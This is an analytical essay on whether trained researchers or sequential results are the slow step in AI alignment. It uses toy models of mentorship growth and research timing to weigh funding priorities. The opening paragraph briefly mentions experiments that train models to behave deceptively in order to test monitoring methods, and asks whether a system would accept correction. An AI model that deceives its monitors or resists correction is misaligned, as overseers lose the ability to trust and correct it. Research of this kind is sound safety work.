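# Are trained researchers the slow step in AI alignment? Tacit knowledge, mentorship and what to fund first

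## The serial-time argument and the claim that people, not results, are what takes time

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. People work on it in two main ways, through theory and through experiment. Alignment theorists use definitions and proofs to study questions such as what it means for a machine to have a goal, or under what conditions a capable system would go on accepting correction. Agent foundations, the most general branch of alignment theory, is the study of agency, goals and reasoning without reference to any particular kind of machine. Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models. For instance, they might train a model to behave deceptively and then check which monitoring methods detect it.

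The foundations, companies and governments that fund alignment research have to decide what to fund first. One factor in that decision is serial time, the calendar time a task needs however many people work on it. A medical trial that follows its patients for ten years takes ten years, whether it employs five nurses or five hundred. If part of alignment research is like that, money that arrives late cannot make up for the lost years.

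There are two explanations of why alignment might need serial time. On the results account, each result depends on earlier results, as a theorem depends on its lemmas. On the people account, capable researchers take years to train, and only other capable researchers can train them. The explanations are compatible but imply different funding priorities, and the writers who first argued from serial time did not distinguish between them.

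### From Yudkowsky's question about growth to Soares's toy model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made an early version of the argument in 2013, while asking whether slow economic growth might be good news. Research on "Friendly AI", his term for AI that would be safe for humanity, seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight than other AI work. Other AI developers could combine many separate pieces and rely on computing power, so their work would parallelize better, meaning that doubling the staff would come closer to doubling the progress. Economic growth supplies staff and computers to both kinds of research, so it would help the other AI work more. Yudkowsky thought the most likely cause of failure was the serial depth of the research needed for a safe design, meaning how much of it had to be done in sequence. He wished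 dangerous AI would arrive by default in 2055 rather than 2035.

Yudkowsky offered this as an impression, without data. One early reply accepted his premises but argued that economic growth would help. Growth saves everybody time, it reasoned, so each researcher can do more work in a career and less has to pass to a successor who starts out ignorant. The reply was concerned with the time lost in handing work from one person to the next, whereas Yudkowsky had been thinking about the depth of the results.

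*A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) illustrates the serial-time argument with hypothetical numbers. Nate Soares, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, was arguing against researchers who defend work that makes AI more capable by saying it advances alignment even more. He supposed that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares thought a wasteful version more realistic, in which 1,800 people work for ten years and a tenth of them do the job correctly half the time. That takes 18,000 person-years to produce the same 900 useful ones.) The remaining 100 person-years form four pieces, each of which takes at least 25 years regardless of funding.

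The four pieces can run side by side. Four people who start today finish in 25 years, not in 100, and the other 900 person-years fit comfortably inside that span. The shortest possible time for the whole is therefore the length of its longest piece:

minimum time = max(5, 25) = 25 years.

Now suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. If research brings AGI forward by two years, to 24, the four long pieces would finish a year too late. This would be true even if the same research completed all 900 of the other person-years as a by-product, because the finishing date depends only on the four long pieces.

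By the same arithmetic, starting the long pieces of work two years late does as much damage as bringing AGI two years closer. Avoiding that delay would cost a funder little, since the long pieces occupy only four people, compared with 180 for the short ones.

But the toy model makes early money urgent only in a fairly narrow range of cases. If AGI is 60 years off, the four could start 30 years from now and still finish. If it is ten years off, they cannot finish, and early money buys only whatever a part-finished piece is worth. Early money is urgent in the cases in between, where the years left slightly exceed the years required. The 25 is an illustrative number, and Soares says his real picture of the field is more complicated. He does claim to believe that serial time is a key resource, and that there will be very little of it, a handful of years with luck, once a rudimentary AGI exists.

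One reader of Soares's note found its vocabulary confusing, because the four 25-year pieces also run in parallel and the five-year pieces also have a minimum length. The reader suggested "more parallelizable" and "less parallelizable" instead of "parallelizable" and "serial". That seems right. Oddly, no piece in the model waits for any other, so all of the serial time is inside the pieces, and we can't tell from the numbers alone why a piece should take 25 years.

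### Generations of researchers

The rest of Soares's note does give reasons, and they are not all of one kind. He doubts that anyone gets something like Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, unless some researcher withdraws for a handful of years to rework the concepts. In such a case the years pass inside one head, with each idea preparing the next, which is the results account on a small scale. (Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, and had help: his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, found him the geometry he needed.)

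Soares's other reason is that, in the worst case, a field needs a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-baked version of the right framework. They have enough technical clarity to work on the remaining confusions and are young enough to find a new way of seeing the problem. He interprets the histories of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics this way. He also quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Economists have since tested that claim on the careers of scientists. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however large and important the field has become. Even the toy model's 25 years seem fast to him for this kind of iteration.

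Three rounds in 25 years come to a little over eight years a round, about long enough for a doctorate and a first research post. So where Soares comes closest to explaining his number, the years are for training people. Some of his readers reasoned similarly. One agreed that using up the remaining years was harmful, but mainly because efforts to recruit talented students had only recently begun and would need time to produce results. Another, trying to restate the argument, suggested that a shift in the field's basic concepts might have to wait for people new to the field, and that this alone could take several years.

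The two accounts are hard to separate here, because nobody can grow up with a half-right framework until somebody has worked one out. Early theory is therefore useful even if later researchers discard most of it, because they learned from it. A funder who believed this would pay for theory early and would not much mind if it turned out wrong, provided students were studying it.

In February 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a highly skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each newcomer with the vision to lead research start in a new direction. Yudkowsky's programme and that of Paul Christiano, a theorist then running his own alignment group, did not help each other. John Wentworth's arrival sped up neither, and Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy each took a different direction again. Soares guessed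 that support staff and one or two like-minded colleagues might double a leader's speed, but his own attempts to get several leaders to work in the same direction had failed. If every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, a hundred leaders would still need 30 years.

That last step assumes that every path has the same fixed length. If the lengths are instead random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of a breakthrough in every year, then *n* researchers on independent paths can expect to wait 30/*n* years for the first breakthrough, exactly what perfect stacking would give. One reader raised this case against Soares, and another raised a mixed one, in which numbers help but every path still has some minimum length. For example, if each path takes at least 20 years plus a random remainder that averages ten, a lone researcher can expect to need 30 years,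 and ten researchers can expect a first success after 20 + 10/10 = 21. The extra people cut the expected random part from ten years to one but leave the 20-year minimum unchanged. The failure to stack doesn't establish what that minimum consists of, which might be a chain of results or the years it takes somebody to become able to see the next step.

The stacking claim both supports and complicates the people account. Soares thinks that people with an intuition that could guide them to a solution are rare, which would make them the scarce input. But the leaders he lists seem to have brought their intuitions with them. If the best researchers mostly ignore one another's programmes, then perhaps nobody trained them in the relevant sense, and mentoring produces able assistants but few successors. The story about generations raises a related difficulty, because it needs young people who absorb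 their teachers' technique but drop their way of framing the problem, and an apprenticeship is liable to pass on both.

### Objections and replies

The person most often cited on the other side is Christiano, who helped invent the now standard method of training language models on human ratings. Wiblin and Harris (2019) published a long interview with him, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In a passage reproduced in Bensinger (2019), *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, the interviewer asked how he would feel if all AI progress, in both safety and capabilities, went 20 per cent faster. Christiano answered that it would not matter much for alignment, that everything would happen sooner, and that it was roughly a wash for the long term.

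Christiano never mentions parallelizing, though some readers have taken his answer as a rejection of the view that safety work parallelizes less well. The question he was answering assumes that safety speeds up as much as everything else, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. His remark earlier in the passage that one more unit of all AI work just brings everything forward by one unit is better evidence of disagreement, because it holds only if extra effort advances alignment as readily as capabilities. Christiano also says he would welcome a world with twice as many people in machine learning if half of them really cared about the long term, even though he concedes that it would leave less time to think about alignment. So he would give up calendar time to get people, and Soares thinks that exchanges of roughly this sort are ruinous.

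The interview is also seven years old. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports that Christiano now expects AI capabilities to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. A uniform speed-up is less worrying when decades remain, so his 2019 answer is weak evidence of what he would say today.

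Another worry is that nobody can tell in advance which work is serial. A commenter on Soares's note argued that putting serial work first requires knowing this, and that plenty of work that proved to be part of the bottleneck had looked parallelizable beforehand. The commenter added that it also requires institutions that get the parallel work done in time, because otherwise the effort fails even if the serial work is complete. Asked why the argument assumed any of this, the commenter conceded that these were not logical requirements, but maintained that the further the world is from meeting them, the weaker the case for favouring work that merely looks serial. I think this weaker version holds, and it is a problem for funders of theory. It is less of a problem for the claim that people are what takes time, because if the hard part is telling which work matters, the field is short of people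 who can tell.

The same commenter observed that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, which may be the most serial of human activities. Engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as the speed of wartime technological progress suggests. The reply was that the choice of examples is no coincidence, and that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once somebody invents a framework, an enormous number of engineers could implement and improve it in parallel.

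This reply defends the argument but also limits it, since it confines serial time to a first stage of unknown length. The wartime comparison does not obviously favour the critic. The Manhattan Project took about three years to build an atomic bomb, but it began after the discovery of fission, and its senior physicists had trained before the war. It is a good illustration of what money can do once early results and trained people exist, but it does not help decide which of the two was slower to produce.

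The division between serial and parallel work also differs from the division between theory and experiment. Soares puts work that is close to behavioural observation of current systems at the parallel end, because many people can observe at once, and work that requires the right concepts at the serial end. His plainest example of parallel work is many researchers studying an artificial mind with good tools for seeing inside it. A commenter answered that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is also partly serial, because somebody first had to find out how to interpret transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) at all, and later findings build on that. If this is right, an empirical researcher's training may also involve waiting for the field's methods to mature.

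Perhaps the most serious objection now is that the work could wait for better tools. A commenter on Soares's note raised an early form of it, imagining alignment as a practical craft, never a full theory, in which researchers align current systems well enough to get their help in aligning the next ones. *Which questions can't we punt?*, published in February 2026, applies a version of this to research on AI strategy. It recommends postponing questions that more capable AI will be better placed to answer, including much of the work on aligning superintelligent systems. It recommends concentrating on the period before the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level, and its guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

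Yet the same article exempts foundational questions, for two reasons. First, AI might automate research within a fixed set of concepts before it can devise new ones, in which case better concepts from humans would make all the later AI labour more useful. Second, at least one foundational question, how entities of vastly different scales can relate to each other in healthy ways, might need new theoretical underpinnings and "a lot of serial time". So if AI help is a short wait away, the case for doing theory early is much weaker, but there is still a case for starting on the conceptual part. On Soares's numbers, however, none of that part would be finished in five years.

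### The people account at full strength

The people account relies on three terms. Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holder has not put into words, or cannot, and that people usually pick up by working together. Research taste is the ability to judge, before anyone knows the outcome, which problems, methods and experiments are worth pursuing. A mentorship chain forms when mentors train people who later become mentors themselves.

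In a mature science, a newcomer can rely on agreed methods. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris in 2019 that alignment researchers disagreed more than those in ordinary academic fields and lacked a mature method of inquiry that everyone expected to make progress. Without such methods, researchers have to rely on taste, which seems slow to acquire. Christiano recalled that his views had shifted around a great deal five years before, less three years before, and less again over the past year. He also thought he had communicated his picture of the problem poorly, and he was working on a statement of it that would make sense to people who had not "spent years thinking in this very weird style". One person's recollections prove little, but they illustrate the account, since a leading researcher had spent years learning something that he had not managed to write down.

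If that is typical, the supply of researchers can grow only so fast. A mentor can train only a few people well at one time, and each of them needs years before training anybody else. Suppose there are ten mentors and each trains two new mentors every six years (the numbers are only for illustration). There would be 30 mentors after six years and 90 after twelve. If the training started six years late, there would be only 30 at year twelve, and new funding at that point could raise their salaries but could not immediately bring their number to 90. Papers can't replace the training, because they don't contain the tacit knowledge that new researchers lack. And if Soares is right about generations, some of the needed insights will come only from the second or third generation of researchers.

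AI may have strengthened the case that people, rather than results, are what takes time. A chain of theorems takes less calendar time when machines can prove them quickly, but choosing what to prove may stay as hard as before. Africa (2026) takes nearly this position in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, arguing that AI is rapidly automating technical execution and that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise, tractable questions and deciding which directions matter. In Africa's view, AI can help brainstorm formal versions of a concern, but a human still has to judge whether a version captures the right thing. Africa concludes that senior researchers with good taste become more valuable as execution gets easier, and that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity. Writing in March 2026, Africa expected this division of labour to hold for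 at least 18 months, until about September 2027, but training a researcher takes several years. Someone who begins an apprenticeship now may finish it after AI systems have acquired taste of their own. The claim that people are the slow step would then be no use for deciding what to fund, even though it had been true in the past.

Two imaginary cases show how the accounts differ. Suppose a theory group disbands but leaves excellent papers behind. On the results account, little is lost because strangers can carry on from the last theorem, while on the people account most of the value is gone. Now suppose the papers burn but the group stays together. On the results account, years of work are lost, while on the people account the group would reconstruct what it needs and go on.

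### What a funder could buy

A funder who takes serial time seriously has at least four things to spend on. The most direct is theory for its results, which means paying the people most likely to produce the needed definitions and theorems and judging them by what they produce. This makes sense if results are the slow step and enough years remain to finish the chain of results, or if AI systems could take over a half-finished chain. It may be hard to fund much of this work. Christiano, discussing the field's needs with Wiblin and Harris, was glad to see anyone with an aptitude for conceptual work try it, but said it was a little hard to put money into.

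A funder could also pay for theory projects as a way to train theorists. The grants might look the same from outside, but success would mean that people came out of the project able to lead another. By that test, a brilliant researcher who takes no students is a terrible choice even if the results are excellent, and a project that goes over old ground under a patient mentor is an excellent one even if it finds little new. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, says that not much current work unarguably tries to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems directly, so there are probably few people who could mentor new theorists.

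General field-building is broader, and means recruiting, training, placing and connecting researchers through courses, fellowships, conferences and shared offices, without tying them to a particular project. It can quite quickly raise the number of people who want to do alignment research. But if the field lacks good mentors, more applicants will lengthen the queue for mentorship unless some of the money goes towards freeing mentors' time or training more mentors. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has analysed when growing a field should come before doing its work directly.

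Novices can also train empirically, by running experiments on existing models under experienced researchers. They can find out within weeks whether a hunch was wrong, which should help them develop judgement, and a supervisor may find it easier to divide an empirical project among several juniors. Christiano gave Wiblin and Harris an argument for this option. Nobody knows exactly which work will matter, he said, so there is value in already having teams, infrastructure and expertise that can turn the best current idea into a working system. Someone who believes the people account could accept all of that and still doubt that experimenting on today's models develops the taste needed for the unsolved conceptual problems.

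## Models of when to train researchers and when to fund research

### Ord's case for growth before research

Training takes years longer than research to produce results, so the choice between them depends on how much time is left. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work changes with the year it is done. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, and AI was Ord's main example.

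He gave one reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that another part of AI mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. A decade of work done later would go to a better-chosen problem.

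But he also gave four reasons to start early. The first is course setting, which means working out whether a movement is heading the right way, and a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. The second is self-improvement, which covers any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. Ord's main examples are formal and informal education and training. The third is growth, which means using labour now to get more labour later, for instance by persuading other people to join. The last is serial depth, which Soares later put at the centre of his toy model. Ord's example is a skyscraper, whose builders must finish one storey before starting the next.

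Ord was least certain about serial depth. It gave him a reason to do some research early rather than save all the researchers for the final year, but he couldn't tell how early. The business examples he knew of ran to a couple of years at most. He made bolder guesses about the other considerations. He thought specific research done in 2014 might well have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while labour spent on growth or course setting might have ten times as much. If both guesses were right, an hour of growth in 2014 was worth at least a hundred hours of research. So he recommended prioritising course setting, self-improvement and growth for about a decade, then research on specific risks. He expected growth to level off once the people who were easiest to interest had joined, and warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

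Ord allowed some exceptions. A field might need early research to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention. Early research might also earn enough academic respect to draw in mainstream researchers, and give fundraisers something concrete to point to. In each case, the research is worth doing early because it helps with course setting, self-improvement or growth. Ord didn't list training the researchers themselves as a reason for early research, but it fits his scheme because he counts informal training as self-improvement.

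Ord's whole analysis assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the sample. The decade he set aside for growth ended in 2024, and his forecast has since moved closer. *Broad Timelines*, which he wrote in March 2026, gives a median of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. He sees about a one-in-five chance that it comes within five years, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three years to a hundred.

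The newer essay lists both foundational research and training promising students as projects that can bring large benefits, but only after some years. If both are slow, a funder can no longer use the delay alone to decide which to do first. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still favoured a balanced portfolio.

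### Early deadlines and the pace of spending

The neglectedness point goes back to a reply to Ord's essay, published within a year of it. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that uncertainty about the deadline strengthens the case for early research. If AI comes soon, only the people already working on the problem can do anything about it, whereas if it comes late, many others will have helped and one more year of work from today's researchers will matter less.

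Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this into a model. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it, so an extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by that total. He then compared safety work for "AI soon" (within 20 years) with work for "AI later" (20 to 70 years away):

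value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (ratio of the two probabilities) × (ratio of how well present work fits each problem) × (total work on the later problem ÷ total work on the soon problem).

A few researchers at the institute guessed each ratio. Multiplying their median guesses gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so direct work on the early problem came out about three times as valuable, even though they thought AI was much more likely to come late.

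His second model supposes that work leads to more work, so that a 1 per cent boost to everything done so far remains a 1 per cent boost permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, not on the total future effort. The median guesses now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable as the early one. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The guesses also varied widely. Those for the total-work ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, enough for one person's numbers to reverse another's conclusion.

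The "soon" period in these models ends in 2035. With a median of 2038, the first ratio would be much closer to 1 today. If the other guesses still held, even the growth model would then favour the early problem. Ord's preference for growth was reasonable with 25 to 35 years left, but the case for it weakens as the date approaches.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated the best spending schedule for a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They tentatively recommended spending at least 5 per cent of capital a year, rising to about 35 per cent if AGI is near and the problem is hard. Funders were spending at most 3 per cent at the time. The model includes a setting for how serial research is, meaning how far it has to be done in sequence. The optimal spending rate was higher when research was highly serial or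 highly parallel than when it was in between. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result surprising and left it for later work.

Their model can't show whether to fund training or research, though, because it combines technical knowledge and skilled researchers into one stock called research. Even the serial setting mixes the results account with the people account, since it represents a field in which progress depends on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Comparing the two accounts requires a model that counts people separately.

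### How fast mentors can multiply

Suppose that during one training cycle each mentor trains *k* people, that a share *p* of those trainees become mentors, and that a share *d* of the existing mentors leave. Then

mentors after one cycle = mentors before × (1 + *kp* − *d*).

In an illustrative model, the field starts with 50 mentors, and each mentor trains four people per four-year cycle. Each cycle, 15 per cent of the trainees become mentors and 10 per cent of the existing mentors leave. The number of mentors therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.15 − 0.1 = 1.5 per cycle, from 50 to 75 after four years and about 113 after eight. Reaching 500 takes 5.7 cycles, or about 23 years. Six full cycles would train about 4,200 people and leave the field with about 570 mentors.

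Here is how the wait changes with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Growth per cycle | Years to reach 500 mentors |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.5 | 23 |
| Eight trainees per mentor | × 2.1 | 12 |
| Two-year cycle | × 1.5 | 11 |
| 100 mentors at the start | × 1.5 | 16 |
| 30 per cent of mentors leave each cycle | × 1.3 | 35 |
| Eight trainees per mentor, but only 10 per cent become mentors | × 1.7 | 17 |

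Doubling *p* would help as much as doubling *k*, since only their product matters. Larger classes may therefore not help. If mentors take on twice as many people but teach each half as well, *p* may fall by half and the field gains nothing.

Academic engineering offers a rough comparison for *p*. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* reports an "academic reproductive number" for each discipline, which is the number of new PhDs per faculty post. It was between 5 and 10 in most disciplines from 2006 to 2021, so a new PhD had roughly a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a job that involves training more PhDs. The number was 17.3 in environmental engineering, a chance of about 6 per cent, and 2.5 in architectural engineering, a chance of about 40 per cent. These differences probably depend more on the number of posts than on how many graduates could do the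 job. Where posts are the limit, a funder can raise *p* fairly quickly by paying for more of them. If *p* is low in alignment because few trainees ever develop good judgement, extra posts will do little to raise it.

The 10 per cent loss rate is optimistic. It implies that people remain mentors for 40 years on average, which seems unlikely in a young field whose members can also work for AI companies.

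Most of the 23 years is slow growth rather than serial time. A funder could free mentors from other duties to teach more, or recruit senior people from neighbouring fields who need only brief retraining before they can mentor. If funding doubled both the trainees per mentor and the number of starting mentors, and halved the training cycle, the wait would fall from 23 years to a little over four.

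What money can't remove is the time it takes to train one person. With a four-year cycle, nobody who starts from scratch today will be mentoring in three years, whatever the budget. That is a true floor, and it is one cycle long. (Getting from 50 mentors to 500 in that single cycle would mean about 61 trainees for each mentor, so in practice the floor is out of reach.)

The minimum time is longer if each generation has to learn from the last, as Soares suggested. Three four-year rounds would take 12 years, even with a thousand extra mentors in the first. This is the strict form of the people account. We can't use the growth formula to test it, because the formula includes the number of mentors but not what each generation adds.

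The two cases call for different funding decisions. If the problem is slow growth, early money is valuable because it compounds. In the example, a field that starts one cycle late has a third fewer mentors at every later date, though a rich funder could make up some of the loss by recruiting. If the problem is a floor of several generations, nobody can make up the loss. With 12 years left, ordinary growth would take the field from 50 mentors to about 170, but a three-generation floor would use up all 12 years before the last generation had done any independent work.

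### When a mentor should take trainees

More mentors are useful only if there is time to use them. Let *H* be the horizon, the years left in which human alignment research can still affect the outcome, and let *T* be the length of the training cycle. A mentor who spends a share *c* of working time on training loses *c* × *T* years of research. The *k* trainees then work for the remaining *H* − *T* years, each producing a fraction *s* of what the mentor produces. Training pays if

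*k* × *s* × (*H* − *T*) > *c* × *T*.

With four trainees, *s* = 0.3, a four-year cycle and half of the mentor's time, this becomes 1.2 × (*H* − 4) > 2, so the horizon must exceed about 5.7 years. These numbers are illustrative too. If each trainee produces only a tenth of what the mentor does, the threshold rises to nine years. If *s* stays at 0.3 but the cycle takes six years, the threshold is 8.5 years.

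A mentor with 12 years left who only did research would produce 12 mentor-years of output. Training one cohort first would take two mentor-years from research and add 9.6, for a total of 19.6. A second cohort, begun after four years, would raise the total to 22.4. A third would finish training with no time left to do research, and the total would drop to 20.4. So the mentor should train two cohorts over the first eight years and then stop training.

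Intriligator and Smith (1966), in *Some Aspects of the Allocation of Scientific Effort Between Teaching and Research*, modelled this kind of problem for national science policy at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In their model, the supply of new scientists depends on the number of scientists who teach and on time. They worked out, among other cases, how to reach a given scientific capability as fast as possible. Cotton-Barratt, in *How valuable is movement growth*, argues more generally that building a movement can't always be better than doing its work. In the example above, doing the work is the better use of the last four years.

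Nobody knows *H*, but suppose it is equally likely to be three years or 13. In the short case, a mentor who trains people loses 1.5 years of research for nothing. In the long case, the net gain is 8.8 years. Training is therefore better on average if a year of research is equally valuable in both cases. Cotton-Barratt argues that research is worth more when the deadline is near. If a mentor-year is then worth more than about six times as much, the mentor should do research instead. His colleagues' median guess was a tenfold difference in total work, which would be enough to reverse the answer, though they had much longer periods in mind.

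The formula also gives a year of research the same value whether it is done today or a decade from now. If research loses 20 per cent of its value with each year of delay, the threshold in the example rises from 5.7 years to about eight. If it loses more than about 26 per cent a year, training is never the better choice, however long the horizon. But nearsightedness favours training, because later research can be aimed better. Ord's disagreement with Cotton-Barratt is largely about which of these effects is bigger.

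The formula leaves out several other factors. Some trainees would have entered the field anyway, and others will end up making AI more capable. Both lower the effective *k*, and the second may also shorten *H*. On the other hand, trainees may eventually train others, and they often help with their mentor's research while they learn.

The formula's biggest weakness is probably that it adds up output as though four people at 0.3 were worth 1.2 mentors. That is fair if the work divides easily. If the remaining work is a chain of results that one person has to think through, four assistants may contribute almost nothing, and *s* would be close to zero for that work. The results account therefore undermines the case for training as well as for late money, unless the trainees go on to start their own lines of work.

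No one simply sets *c*, either. Freitas and Macho-Stadler (2014) modelled how a senior scientist divides time between research and training a junior. The division depends on the project, how much the senior scientist cares about training, and the junior's likely ability. They also analysed how a regulator could influence the outcome. A funder of alignment research is in a similar position to the regulator. Mentors who win grants and reputation only for papers will tend to teach less than the field needs, even when teaching would be the better use of their time.

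### When funding theory is also training

In the models so far, research and training compete for a mentor's time. In alignment theory they are arguably the same activity, because people learn theory by doing it alongside someone who already can. If much of the skill is tacit, novices have nowhere to pick it up without funded theory projects. A grant for theory then pays for both results and the training of future theorists, and training takes less time away from research than *c* suggests, because mentors do some of their research while teaching.

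Theory grants would also keep existing mentors in the field. In the growth model, losing half the mentors sets the field back by nearly seven years, the time it takes to double again at 1.5 per cycle. If the last few leave, the number of mentors in the model stays at zero. This may matter more for a small specialism like agent foundations than for a large field, where one departure makes little difference.

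The argument fits Ord's scheme. Nearsightedness is a problem for results, because today's theorems may be about the wrong thing. It matters less for skill, provided that what somebody learns on the wrong problem helps with the right one. A funder could agree with Ord that research in itself should wait and still fund theory early, as self-improvement.

However, the argument holds only if the skill gained in empirical work transfers badly to theory. If it transfers well, training people through experiments and then moving them into theory is a more efficient way to produce theorists. Suppose, again for illustration, that the same money and mentoring time can train four people through theory projects or eight through experiments, where a supervisor can divide the work more easily. Let *f* be the output of an empirically trained person who moves into theory, as a fraction of the output of somebody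 trained in theory. If all eight move, the empirical route eventually produces more theory when 8 × *f* > 4, or *f* > 1/2. The time it takes them to convert would raise this threshold, while the value of the experiments themselves would lower it.

Discussions of theory and experiment tend to ignore that mathematicians, theoretical physicists and computer scientists also learn to do theory, and that universities already pay for their training. If their skills carry over, an alignment funder can recruit them and pay only to retrain them for alignment. The argument therefore holds only if part of the skill is specific to alignment theory, beyond any general gap between theory and experiment. The most plausible candidate is judging whether a definition captures the worry that prompted it, which mathematicians working within agreed definitions rarely have to do.

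Physics offers some indirect evidence on how well research skill transfers. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) compares the research areas of high-energy physicists in 2000–2009 with those in 2015–2019. Overall, the shifts were consistent with physicists limiting how much new material they had to learn, given what they already knew. Even within one branch of physics, a distant move seems to take enough effort to affect where people go. That is mildly encouraging for the theory-as-training argument, but the study doesn't measure how good the physicists were in their new areas. Also, a move that requires a lot of learning can still take less effort than training somebody new.

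### What could loosen either constraint

A funder might also try to change the constraints themselves. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, introduces the idea of "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows people or machines to divide up research, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. Phil Trammell is head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI. Standard growth models let research go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it. In his model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

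useful effort = min(raw research inputs, what parallelization technology can absorb).

He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. Engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, so even a very large team could not double productivity in ten minutes. Hiring more engineers raises the first quantity. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the second by letting engineers test many changes at once.

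Both accounts of alignment fit this model. If the field is short of trained people, the first quantity is the smaller one, and training helps. If the work can't absorb more people, training adds nothing until somebody finds a way to split the problem up, for instance with a shared set of definitions that lets strangers work on separate lemmas. Trammell thinks that a lack of inputs has usually been the more important limit in the history of technology. That slightly favours the view that alignment is short of trained people, although his inputs include equipment as well as researchers, and he isn't writing about alignment.

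He divides the limits on parallel AI research into two kinds. The first is serial depth, which means that some computations in an experiment must wait for others. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening any one sequence requires advances such as faster chips. The second is coordination, without which researchers will duplicate work and miss one another's results. Coordination should be much easier for AI researchers than for people, because a new copy starts with the original's knowledge and can read its code and logs "without years of education or onboarding".

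That last difference matters a great deal for the people account, because in the mentor model every new researcher takes *T* years to train. Once a single AI system has the necessary skill, it can be copied in almost no time, and the growth formula stops applying. Copying helps less in the results account, because a thousand copies still have to wait for an experiment to finish or for an idea that depends on an earlier one. So AI could suddenly remove a shortage of trained people while leaving much of the serial time needed to get results.

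Trammell points out, however, that copies share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. If alignment needs newcomers who see the problem differently from their teachers, as Soares believes, many identical researchers could be a poor substitute for them. But Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

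Parallelization also affects how much time alignment researchers have. In Trammell's model, once AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates as the standard models predict only if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, progress accelerates more slowly. If it improves even more slowly, AI research may settle at a higher growth rate without accelerating indefinitely. Alignment researchers would have more time in the last two cases, so training would be more likely to be worthwhile.

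Until AI can do every part of research, the number of capable people still sets a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives that limit for the extreme case of unlimited computing power. Let *L* be the amount of human research labour and α the share of research tasks that AI can do. Let σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measure how easily plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Research capacity can then never exceed

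*L* ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With σ at 0.5, automating half of the tasks caps research capacity at four times the human labour, and automating 90 per cent caps it at a hundred times. If σ is close to zero, so that tasks can hardly replace one another, the caps are about two and ten times. Each cap is proportional to *L*, so doubling the number of people who can do the remaining tasks doubles it. If those tasks need research taste, *L* should count only people who have it, and training them becomes more valuable as automation advances. Once every task is automated (α = 1), human labour no longer limits research and there is no reason to train anyone. The horizon in the break-even formula therefore ends on that date, even if it is still undecided whether alignment will succeed.

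Nobody has measured most of these quantities. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping. His full paper also proposes checking which past improvements on such a problem would have worked without the others. Those that work alone could have been made all at once, while the rest probably had to come in order. Both tests need an agreed score for progress, which alignment theory doesn't yet have.

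## Laboratory and historical studies of knowledge that papers do not carry

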